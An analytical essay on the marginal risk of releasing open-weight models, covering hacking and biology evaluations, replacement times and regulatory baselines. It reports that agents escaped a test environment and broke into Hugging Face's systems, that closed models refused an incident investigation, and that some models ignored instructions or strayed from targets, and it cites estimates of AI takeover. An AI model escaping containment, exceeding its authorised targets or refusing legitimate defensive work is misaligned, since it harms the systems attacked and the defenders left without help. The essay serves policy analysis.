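The saturation claim is that releasing another open model adds no risk when equally capable ones are already available. It gives no reason to think that a better model would add none, and hacking tests in the summer of 2026 showed how soon a better one can arrive.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open model at hacking. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 a month later. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on a test of building attacks from known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, against 24% for GLM-5.2. On AISI's simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. K3 also finished all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done in the agencies' earlier tests.

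The best closed models remained far ahead. They reached step 28.5 on average, and two of them finished the network in six and seven of ten attempts, respectively. In the Chrome test, they ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, in about 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 never did. The agencies call their results preliminary, and they ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. CAISI's earlier report had given GLM-5.2 21.4% on the same Chrome test, so differences of a few points may come from the set-up.

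TechInformed confirms that Moonshot then published K3's weights, which it had promised to release by 27 July. If hacking risk had levelled off at GLM-5.2's ability, it stayed level for about six weeks.

In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The security firm Irregular later tested it on 13 multi-stage simulated attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for any open model. Irregular's scenarios differ from AISI's network, so the results don't show whether GLM-5.3 was ahead of K3, or by how much.

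Defenders of open release can reply that harm may instead level off because something other than the model starts to hold misusers back. A stronger model would then add little, just as a better plan doesn't help a burglar who already has a good one but can't pick the lock. AISI's network has no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so K3's one complete attack shows what it could do against a small, badly defended company. Better-defended companies may still be out of reach for both K3 and the next open model.

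People often say that novices in biology are held back by a lack of hands-on laboratory skill, which no chatbot can supply. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and solving laboratory problems. Those results are for the best models, open or closed, and the report estimates that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones in general ability. But in a 2025 study by the organisation Active Site, language models helped novices in a real laboratory less than those results would suggest.

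Researchers from SecureBio and the research institute RAND then read the participants' exchanges with the models. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, they found that the models often gave wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was probably not the only obstacle. This weakens the case that biological risk has levelled off, because if the models' mistakes held novices back, a more accurate open model could help them more.

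The risk from models' chemistry knowledge also seems to have room to grow. In October 2026, Scale AI published a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, developed with CAISI (by then renamed CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 leading models answered roughly half the questions correctly on average, and the best got about 67%. The article doesn't separate open models from closed ones. But because scores vary this much and even the best is far from perfect, a new open model could easily know more dangerous chemistry than the last one.

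### Defenders use open models too

Open models also help people prevent harm, which lowers the marginal risk of a release and can make it negative. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company then had to analyze more than 17,000 actions by the attackers, according to SC Media.

Hugging Face's staff first tried closed models, but Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of the work (Fortune, 2026). The logs contained real attack commands, and the company complains in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the providers' filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. With AI doing the analysis, the team finished in hours what would usually take days, and no stolen credentials left the company.

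This is a clear benefit of having an open model when closed ones won't help. It is harder to say how much GLM-5.2 added to what other open models could already do. An investigator, like an attacker, may need only one model that is good enough. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2, Hugging Face could have tried DeepSeek V4 Pro, which may have been able to do the job, since reading logs is probably easier than carrying out a 32-step attack.

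That July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights. They argued that open models "broaden defensive capability" and that defenders need models "with comparable capabilities" to those of attackers, CBS News reported. The signatories accepted that open models carry "real and distinct risks". Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a few days later that he disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Guillaume Princen, who runs the company's international business, has said that open models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. Both sides have money at stake, since many of the signatories sell or host open models and Anthropic sells closed ones.

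The letter makes a good case against leaving defenders with weaker models than attackers have, but it is a poor argument for releasing one more model of the same ability. If nine comparable models already give attackers all they need, defenders may gain nothing from a tenth either.

A tenth model could still help defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders obey rules that attackers ignore. A hospital may refuse to run a Chinese model on its network, or its insurer may forbid it, while a criminal doesn't care where a model comes from. An American model as good as GLM-5.3 could help many defenders and hardly any attackers.

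A new model with the same hacking skill that was more reliable at following instructions would help defenders more than attackers. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash strayed from its assigned target at least 4.5% of the time, compared with less than 2.5% for the other models. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 also repeatedly ignored instructions. An attacker may not mind this, but a company testing its own systems does, because a model that strays could damage something it has no permission to touch.

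Other differences favour attackers. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender must guard against all of them. He also cites early polling in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers would have the advantage in the short term. When a new model finds a few more flaws, attackers can benefit at once, but defenders benefit only after someone has fixed them.

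The order in which people get access can shift the balance between attackers and defenders. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai spent its two-week delay testing the model with vetted security partners. Open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, which AISI sees as a chance for defenders to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic let only registered organisations use their models that are best at exploiting flaws. A company in Hugging Face's position could get the help it needs from those models if it had registered before the attack, though it would still have to send its logs to someone else.

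### Measuring what a second model adds

None of these evaluations measures how much a second comparable model helps people who want to do harm. AISI, CAISI and SaferAI compared open models with closed ones, or a new open model with an older one, and OpenAI compared gpt-oss with competing open models. All of them scored each model separately. The tests therefore don't measure what a misuser could do by dividing a task between two models, or by trying the second when the first failed.

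A Security's results come closest, by accident. GLM-5.3 was the only model that found every planted flaw at least once in three runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found more per run but missed at least one flaw all three times. Someone who had only DeepSeek would therefore have found every flaw by adding GLM-5.3, though the test can't show whether a fourth DeepSeek run would have been enough. The same holds for a company looking for flaws in its own software.

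A proper experiment would give one group the existing open models and another group the same models plus the new one. The expected effect is small, so the experiment would have to be large. If the new model raised the success rate from 20% to 22%, researchers would need about 6,600 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to agree on what belongs in the baseline, which is often hard, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cited by Zhang.

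In hacking, AI agents can make the attempts themselves. AISI estimates that a full-length run of GLM-5.2 on its simulated network costs about $46, so 13,200 runs would cost around $600,000, which a government institute or a large developer could afford. In biology, thousands of novices would have to make the attempts in real laboratories.

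## Releases just above the open frontier

The symmetry argument works only if an equally good open model is already out. Many releases don't quite meet that condition because the new model is slightly better than every open one. Such a release has some marginal benefit and some marginal risk, since users and misusers both get a better model than they could download before. But if the developer had kept the weights back, another company would probably have published an equally good model before long. The release's replacement time is how long that would have taken.

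Suppose a model like this brings 50 units of benefit and 30 of harm a month, on top of what existing open models bring. With a replacement time of four months, the release adds 200 units of benefit and 120 of harm, a net gain of 80. With a replacement time of one month, it adds 50 and 30, a net gain of 20. If T is the replacement time in months, and b and h are the monthly benefit and harm:

net effect = T × (b − h)

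A shorter replacement time makes the net effect of a release smaller, but doesn't change whether it is good or bad. If a model did 50 units of harm and 30 of good each month, publishing it would do a net harm of 80 units if its replacement came after four months, and 20 if it came after one. If a rival would have released something similar next month, a developer has good reason to worry less about the decision, but that is no reason to think publishing is right.

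### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

The time a model stays ahead of other open models is a rough measure of its replacement time. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 both raised the open frontier and alarmed investors, but their leads differed greatly in length.

DeepSeek's R1, published in January 2025, was the first open reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) to compete with OpenAI's closed o1, according to Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025). It scored 60 on the Intelligence Index of the time. *Grok 3 Beta Catapults in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Provence, 2025) lists Meta's open Llama 3.3 70B at 41. R1's margin over the previous best open model was therefore at most 19 points, and possibly smaller, because Alibaba's QwQ 32B Preview had already overtaken Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in November 2024.

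R1 had led for about four months when Alibaba released Qwen3, which looked strong enough to unseat it, according to *Qwen3 Takes On DeepSeek-R1*. In late May DeepSeek released an update that raised R1's score to 68 and made it the clear leader among open models, as Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek's R1 leaps over xAI, Meta and Anthropic* (2025) reports. By August a newer Qwen3 led the updated R1 by 64 points to 59 on a revised index, according to figures Willison (2025) quotes.

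Kimi K3's lead was smaller and shorter. At its launch in July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 points, against 51 for GLM-5.2, which CAISI (2026) had judged probably the most capable open model when it came out in June. K3 has almost four times as many parameters as GLM-5.2 and cost about three times as much per task, so not everyone could benefit from the extra six points. Moonshot published K3's weights in late July. In mid-August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which tied with K3 at 60 on an updated index, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai released the GLM-5.3 weights about two weeks later, so K3 led the downloadable models alone for about a month.

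Other leads in 2026 were even shorter. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) ranked that model first among open models on 20 April with 54 points, and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro had tied it by 30 April. The best open model a month before K2.6 had scored 50, so K2.6 led by at most four points.

| Open model | Margin over the next best open model | Time until another open model matched it |
|---|---|---|
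| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | At most 19 points | About four months |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | At most 4 points | Ten days or less |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 7 points | About six weeks |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 6 points | About a month |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 14 points | Still ahead on 3 December |

The margins come from different versions of the index, so points in different rows aren't equivalent. K3.1 Pro also shows that leads don't always get shorter from year to year.

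When developers decide whether to release a model, they can't know how soon another open model will replace it. On 8 June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M3* (2026) predicted that the Chinese company MiniMax's new model would lead open models by one point once MiniMax published the weights, about ten days later. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. The size of a lead is also uncertain at first. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably Kimi K3 did real work. Artzi (2026), a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, wrote in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that it would take weeks to see how far the Chinese models had closed the gap, because public benchmarks had become "a very poor measure of model capability".

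A release's lead can also differ from its replacement time, which is how long other developers would have taken to match it if it had never been released. Rival developers could learn from DeepSeek's published methods and R1's visible reasoning, so without R1 they might have needed longer than four months to reach its level. K3's lead is probably a better guide to its replacement time, because Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by further fine-tuning its own GLM-5.2 and would probably have done so without K3.

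Replacement times also vary between people. GLM-5.3 accepts only text, while K3 can also read images. Someone who used K3 to read scanned forms couldn't switch to GLM-5.3, but a hacker could, and would have gained by switching. These differences can turn a net benefit into a net harm. In the example, if ordinary users would have waited four months for a replacement and misusers only one, the release adds 200 units of benefit and 30 of harm. If ordinary users would have waited one month and misusers four, it adds 50 units of benefit and 120 of harm.

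### Effects that outlast the lead

Some effects of a release don't grow in proportion to the replacement time. If L stands for lasting benefits minus lasting harms:

net effect = T × (b − h) + L

If L is −40, the release in the example still does 40 units of net good when a replacement takes four months, breaks even at two months, and does 20 units of net harm at one month. A shorter lead leaves less time for the benefits to offset any lasting harm.

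Most lasting effects don't belong in L at full value, because the replacement would have had similar ones a little later. Suppose someone uses a new model to start a pandemic. If they would have done the same with another open model a month later, the release brought the disaster forward by a month, which is much less bad than causing it. But the release caused the whole disaster if something would have stopped them during that month, or if the replacement would have lacked the knowledge they needed. The harm from the release then includes deaths long after the replacement comes out. The risk also may not depend much on how long the lead lasts, since someone who only wants a set of instructions may need the model for one afternoon.

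Earlier release also gives defenders less time to prepare. How much this matters depends on what they would have done with the time. Axios reported that Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Z.ai warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights. If those organisations need two weeks to fix the flaws a new model can exploit, publishing at once would leave them all exposed. A two-week delay would prevent most of that harm, and a four-month delay would prevent hardly any more.

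Biology is different because defences take much longer to build. Anthropic's Dario Amodei worries that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into weapons, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID vaccine programme, as an example. If defenders need three years, one developer delaying a model by a month gives them less than 3% of that time. The delay would help much more if other developers held back too.

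People also keep using and modifying a model after better ones come out. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* counts 151,448 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face. Some of these will stay in use because a business built its software around them. But derivatives can also be more capable than the original. Z.ai raised GLM-5.2's score by seven points without a new base model, and any well-funded group that downloaded GLM-5.2 could also have trained it further. A developer who publishes a model slightly above the open frontier therefore also gives others a starting point for stronger ones.

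The effects of published training methods last even longer. These methods save other developers money, which speeds up AI progress, so whether they are a benefit or a harm depends on whether faster progress is good.

### When a small step carries most of the risk

The example so far has used fixed monthly figures, but these depend on how capable the model is. If benefit rises smoothly with capability while harm jumps at a certain level, the release that crosses that level adds much more harm than the releases before and after it, without a matching jump in benefit.

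Suppose each extra point on a capability index adds 5 units of benefit a month. Harm is 10 units a month while the best open model scores below 60, and 90 units a month once it scores 60 or more.

| Best open score rises from | Added benefit a month | Added harm a month |
|---|---|---|
| 57 to 59 | 10 | 0 |
| 59 to 61 | 10 | 80 |
| 61 to 63 | 10 | 0 |

Each of the three steps is two points, but only the one from 59 to 61 crosses the threshold and adds harm. A developer who thinks of that release as a modest improvement will badly underestimate the risk. Even if another model would have crossed the threshold a month later, the release causes a net harm of 70.

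Hacking tests suggest that harm could jump when a model starts finishing attacks. ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome, gives credit for progress through several stages. A model first has to reach the faulty code and crash the program, then read and write memory it shouldn't have access to, then take over what the program does next, and finally run its own code. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage when UK AISI and CAISI tested it, so its whole score came from unfinished attacks. Because unfinished attacks don't let an intruder in, a model's score can climb for some time with little added danger.

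GLM-5.3 scored seven points higher than GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis' index, but in Z.ai's own tests it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4%. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. The test scores don't prove that real harm rose sharply.

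Harm may rise gradually as models improve, rather than jump, partly because targets differ. If a new model can break into the worst-defended tenth of companies, and the next can break into another tenth, each company has its own threshold but the total harm rises gradually. This fits hacking and fraud better than biology. People who want to make biological weapons also differ in skill, so their overall chance of success may rise gradually too, but a single success could cause a pandemic.

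Benefits can jump as well. A model that gets a long accounting task right 60% of the time needs someone to check everything it does, while a company might let a model that gets it right 99% of the time run alone. If benefits jump at a lower level of capability than harms do, a release that falls between the two levels can do a lot of good at little risk.

Developers can try to keep a model below a dangerous threshold by removing the relevant skill. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November 2026 that Tencent had reduced its Hy4 model's hacking abilities before release, and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability,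 "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm".

If this worked for K3.1 Pro, its 14-point lead made it much more useful without making it much more dangerous. But Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that no current method completely removes the risk.

### Greenblatt's estimate for biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated what would happen if developers published the weights of models that had reached that threshold.

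Greenblatt estimates that about 100,000 more people would die each year on average, nearly all because of a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. COVID killed around 30 million people, and he thinks such open models would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so 100,000 requires either an increase of about 0.33 points or some pandemics much worse than COVID. He stresses that the estimate is very uncertain. It depends heavily on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are, and one well-publicised attack could inspire others.

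He values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that through economic benefits alone, publishing the weights would have to raise world output by 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same model as a closed service, and he doubts that it would.

Greenblatt still thinks the benefits of releasing such models are probably larger than the costs, because he is more worried about later AI systems that could do all human intellectual work. He estimates a roughly 30% chance that those later systems take control from humans, and puts expected deaths from AI at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open models help researchers outside the big companies work on this problem, since they can study and modify the models freely. Open models also make the public more aware of what AI can do.

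Greenblatt's figures imply that the benefit needed is tiny. Twenty per cent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so if a year of open release lowers that expected toll by more than about one part in 16,000, it saves more lives than the 100,000 lost to it. But nobody can measure an effect that small, and open release could easily raise the toll instead. He accepts that open models also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. He also writes that the benefits would be much smaller if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

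His estimate compares a world where open models have reached this level with one where none have and closed models have good safeguards, so it doesn't apply in full to any single release. If the first developer to cross the threshold did so a month before the next, its release would account for about 8,000 expected deaths. A developer who published an equally capable model later would add far fewer. The benefits for safety research shrink in the same way, because researchers gain less from another suitable model if they already have one or will have one next month.

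Greenblatt doesn't campaign for such releases, which he says would impose "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in future risk, but he thinks people worried about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against them either. He wants developers to test their models properly and to filter virology out of the training data. He guesses that filtering might cut the risk by half or two-thirds. He thinks better screening by companies that make DNA to order could remove most of the risk at this level of capability.

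He thinks publishing weights will probably become bad once models can speed up progress on AI algorithms about 1.5 times, or can copy themselves to new computers and keep running without human help. He also thinks the case against publishing gets much stronger once models can speed up research into new biological weapons. At any capability level, he opposes releases that reveal important new methods that the main rival developers don't already know, though he thinks AI companies leak so much that this objection is seldom decisive.

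### How near the frontier open models should be

Since nobody can measure these quantities well, much of the policy debate is about what to do before the evidence comes in. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues for publishing by default. It criticises what it sees as a growing consensus among American companies that open models should stay behind the frontier and frontier models should stay closed. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was behind the company's own closed models, including GPT-5, which came out two days later. Meta delayed its largest open model and suggested it might keep its strongest future models closed.

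The commentary proposes that governments restrict a powerful open model only if reliable evidence shows an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. These include filters in the apps that use a model and checks by companies that sell dangerous materials. Otherwise, the commentary warns, businesses and public agencies will have to rent essential technology from a few companies. The proposal would allow a rule requiring developers to get outside evaluations before release and document their decision.

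This approach puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, which is reasonable for a product that a company can recall. It is much less reasonable for open weights, because the best evidence of harm may arrive after everyone has a copy. The commentary also relied on the evidence available in August 2025, when it judged that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Less than a year later, K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network. But the commentary is right that precaution has drawbacks that are hard to see, such as useful tools that never get built.

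People who want open models to stay behind the closed frontier want defenders to have months to prepare before open models catch up. That lead time has been shrinking in hacking, and a release just above the open frontier shortens it further.

China's government has proposed rules that could slow the open frontier. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), the draft covers technology for models that meet certain thresholds, including two trillion parameters, 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, or a place in the world's top 10 on relevant leaderboards. K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the size threshold. The rules would not restrict access through websites and APIs. Chinese companies made nearly all the recent leading open models, so strict rules would probably lengthen replacement times. A developer elsewhere that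 published a slightly better model would then be responsible for its good and bad effects for longer.

The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, wants American companies to publish models that are better than the best Chinese open models but still safe enough to release. It describes the range of models that meet both requirements as real but possibly narrow. That range narrows as Chinese open models improve, because an American model then has to be more capable, and probably more dangerous, to beat them. Under the proposal, companies that want protection from antitrust law so they can cooperate on security would have to publish open models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. A predictable schedule would mean that each model is replaced sooner, so each release would matter less.

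In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic denied ever having wanted to ban open models, as it is often accused of doing. Amodei, who wrote the statement, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the criminals. He wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks the tests would have to be global and include China.

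Under this proposal, a model's distance from the open frontier doesn't matter in itself, so a model slightly above it would face the same tests as one slightly below. Amodei doesn't say what should happen to an open model that fails these tests when people can already download an equally dangerous one. Blocking it would prevent little harm, but allowing its release would weaken the test for the next model.

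The companies that signed the July letter in favour of open weights stressed competition, arguing that open models create rivalry among chip makers and cloud companies as well as model developers, and keep customers from depending on one provider (Microsoft, 2026). Amodei agreed with much of this. Critics such as David Sacks say that safety rules could entrench the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Testing costs money, so the risk is real, though the exemption for less capable models would reduce it.

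Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues for waiting before campaigning to ban powerful open models. He expects governments to ban them eventually, but thinks a campaign now would fail and use up goodwill. He thinks people dislike preparing for disasters but readily overreact after a small one, so advocates should press for early action only where waiting for a small disaster, or "first foreshock", would be too late. He believes this is true of a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would hide its plans until it was ready, but not of criminals using open models to hack companies. He argues that hacking would cause billions of dollars of damage, and that governments would act long before the internet collapsed.

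Bioterrorism worries him more, but he expects warning signs there too. Most past attacks by individuals or groups killed nobody. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that an attack that kills two people would make governments panic. This assumes that harm rises gradually, and if it instead jumps at a threshold, the first visible attack could be catastrophic.

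The strongest objection, which Alexander raises himself, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attempts between the point where AI doubles an attack's effectiveness and the point where it multiplies it by a thousand. If effectiveness doubles every four months, it takes three years to go from twice to about a thousand times. If there is on average one AI-assisted attempt a year, the chance of seeing none in that time is about 5%, and if there is one every five years, it is about 55%. Alexander expects better models to make attempts more frequent, and he thinks hacking alone would probably get governments' attention.

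Alexander's plan also depends on a ban working after the first small disaster. A ban would stop new releases, but people would keep the models they had already downloaded, including the one that prompted the ban. He is less concerned about open models than he was a decade ago because most people who download one can use it but can't improve it the way a large AI company can. That is true of a lone terrorist, but much less true of a government or a rich criminal group.

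## Judging each release against the last

A developer deciding whether to publish a model usually compares it with the models people can already download. Once published, the new model becomes part of the baseline for the next developer's comparison. Because the baseline shifts with each release, ten releases can each add a little harm over the one before without anyone comparing the tenth with the world before the first.

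Perfect measurements of every step would add up to the whole increase in harm, just as marginal benefits add up to the total benefit. Evaluators can miss harm when they check each step against a fixed allowance without adding up the steps, or when the steps are too small for tests to detect. Suppose each of ten new models scores 2 points higher than the last on a hacking test with a margin of error of 3 points. Each developer can honestly report no significant difference from the best open model, yet the score has risen by 20 points. A percentage allowance lets harm grow even faster because the increases compound. If each release may raise the risk by 10%, ten releases can raise it by about 160%.

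Judging each release only against the last can miss harm that builds up over many releases. This problem arises when models keep getting slightly better, or when harm grows with the number of people using a risky model. It doesn't arise when harms have levelled off, because further releases then add none.

### Warnings about a moving baseline

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper on developers' safety policies, describes two baselines. A pre-AI baseline includes only older technology, such as what people had in 2023. A post-AI baseline also includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers don't consistently say which one they use. The paper warns that under a post-AI baseline, every model can look safe on its own while the total risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers state their baseline and be ready to reduce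 the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the same danger as a "boiling frog" dynamic, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up, and credits the point to Alaga and Chen (2025). The paper adds that developers also compare new models with human performance, their own previous models or competitors' models, so two companies can both report a small marginal risk and mean different things. One of the unsolved problems it lists is how to track total risk when companies measure risk in different ways.

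In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) object most strongly to judging each release against the last when the models are open, calling it "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". A company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but an open one stays in the baseline permanently. They would still let developers compare a new model with existing ones, as long as they also make other comparisons. They also want wider safety margins for open models, such as a limit set halfway to the ability of a human expert.

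Regulators can compare a product with its predecessor without letting risk rise. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But a new train usually replaces an old one, while old open models stay available after a new release. Ten equally dangerous models can be more dangerous together than one alone, if they bring in more users or if misusers combine them.

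### Ten releases under three rules

All these warnings concern harm. To see what happens when a rule also counts benefits, suppose ten open models come out one after another and each adds 1 unit of harm. The first adds 3 units of benefit, and each later model adds 20% less than the one before. The fifth adds 1.23 units, the sixth 0.98 and the tenth 0.40.

A regulator could use any of these rules:

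- **Step allowance:** a model may add up to 2 units of harm over the best open model.
- **Benefit test:** a model's added benefit must exceed its added harm.
- **Total cap:** all the releases together may add up to 2 units of harm, counted from before the first.

| Rule | Releases allowed | Total benefit | Total harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step allowance | 10 | 13.4 | 10 | 3.4 |
| Benefit test | 5 | 10.1 | 5 | 5.1 |
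| Total cap | 2 | 5.4 | 2 | 3.4 |

The step allowance lets through five models that do more harm than good. The total cap avoids the shifting baseline but has almost the same net result, because it blocks three models that would have done more good than harm. A cap of 5 units would have matched the benefit test, but nobody could have known to choose 5 without estimating the benefits. Using a fixed baseline for harm therefore solves only part of the problem.

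Small gains from each release can also mislead people who want to block releases. The sixth to tenth models each add less than 1 unit of benefit, but together they add 3.3. If each added only 0.3 units of harm, a regulator who blocked all five because each seemed nearly useless would give up a net gain of 1.8 units.

Other industries use fixed risk allowances successfully. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites the American limit on failures that would prevent an aircraft from landing safely, one in a billion per flight-hour. Because the limit applies to each hour, total risk can grow with the number of flights. This is reasonable because an extra hour of flying is worth about as much as the hours before it. If each new open model is worth less than the last, a fixed allowance becomes too generous.

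The paper's example from rocket launches is closer to a total cap. American regulators used to limit the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast to 30 in a million each, and later replaced those limits with one of 100 in a million for all three combined. A similar rule for AI might set one risk allowance for all of a year's open releases. But if the allowance were first come, first served, each developer would have a reason to rush its release.

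### Where the benefit test fails

The benefit test needs estimates of both benefit and harm. Small errors in these estimates reduce the net gain only slightly, because a model near the cut-off does about as much harm as good. A regulator who overestimated every benefit by 50% would allow seven releases, and the net gain would be 4.9 units instead of 5.1.

Underestimating harm can have much worse consequences. Ziosi and colleagues mention robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning in which planners test each option against many possible futures. The table does this for the ten releases, using three possible values for the harm each one adds.

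| Stop after | Net if each adds 1 unit of harm | Net if each adds 2 | Net if each adds 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 releases | 3.4 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 3 releases | 4.3 | 1.3 | −1.7 |
| 5 releases | 5.1 | 0.1 | −4.9 |
| 10 releases | 3.4 | −6.6 | −16.6 |

A regulator who believes that each release adds 1 unit of harm will stop after five. If each release actually adds 2, almost all of the net benefit disappears. Compared with stopping after five, stopping after three loses 0.8 units of net benefit if the harm is 1 and gains 1.2 if it is 2. The regulator could also allow a fourth model later if the harm turned out to be small, but couldn't take back a fifth if the harm turned out to be large.

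Benefits are also hard to estimate. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, maritime regulators work out how much benefit should outweigh one death by looking at aviation, where they estimate benefits from companies' revenue. Measuring benefits by revenue would badly undervalue open models, which took only about 4% of revenue on OpenRouter in Nagle and Yue's data. Ziosi and colleagues point out that cost-benefit analysis handles public goods and unquantifiable harms poorly. Many of the claimed benefits of open models, such as independent research, are public goods.

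The benefit test can also fail when two models come out at about the same time. Suppose each would add 1 unit of benefit and 0.8 of harm if released alone. Ordinary users need only one of them, so together they add just 1.1 units of benefit. But misusers can combine the two models' strengths, so the harm rises to 1.9 units. Each model passes the test against the models already out, but releasing both does a net harm of 0.8 units. In June 2026, MiniMax and Z.ai planned releases only days apart, so this could easily happen.

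Raman and colleagues write that no benefit could justify risks they class as intolerable, such as a model substantially helping terrorists build weapons of mass destruction. For risks below that level, they want regulators to give guidance on weighing them against benefits.

British nuclear regulation combines the two approaches. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, a common rule requires operators to reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. In the paper's view, regulators should consider benefits when they set the upper limit, but the usual guidance is not to consider them again when applying it.

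For open models, this would mean a benefit test for each release and a ceiling on total harm. In the example, a low ceiling of 4 units of harm reduces the net gain only from 5.1 to 4.9, because the last release it blocks would have added little net benefit.

### What rivals have released and what they might release

Developers who compare their models with those already openly available can argue that they can't undo what others have released, so withholding an equally dangerous model protects hardly anyone.

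This reply is correct and consistent with the benefit test, which doesn't count the harm from earlier models against a new one. The test blocks the sixth model in the example only because that model would add 1 unit of harm and 0.98 units of benefit. But the reply doesn't justify the step allowance, because a developer can treat past releases as settled and still ask whether the next one is worth the harm it would add.

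The reply is much weaker when a company counts models that rivals haven't released yet. A comment on the LessWrong post *Marginal risk is BS* gives the example of three developers who each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 99.2%. With only two developers it would be 96%, so each developer can claim to add only 3.2 percentage points.

If the three developers act one after another and each counts only those who went before, the first adds 80 points, the second 16 and the third 3.2, for a total of 99.2. But if each assumes that the other two will go ahead, each claims only 3.2 points. Their claims then total 9.6 points, leaving 89.6 attributed to no one.

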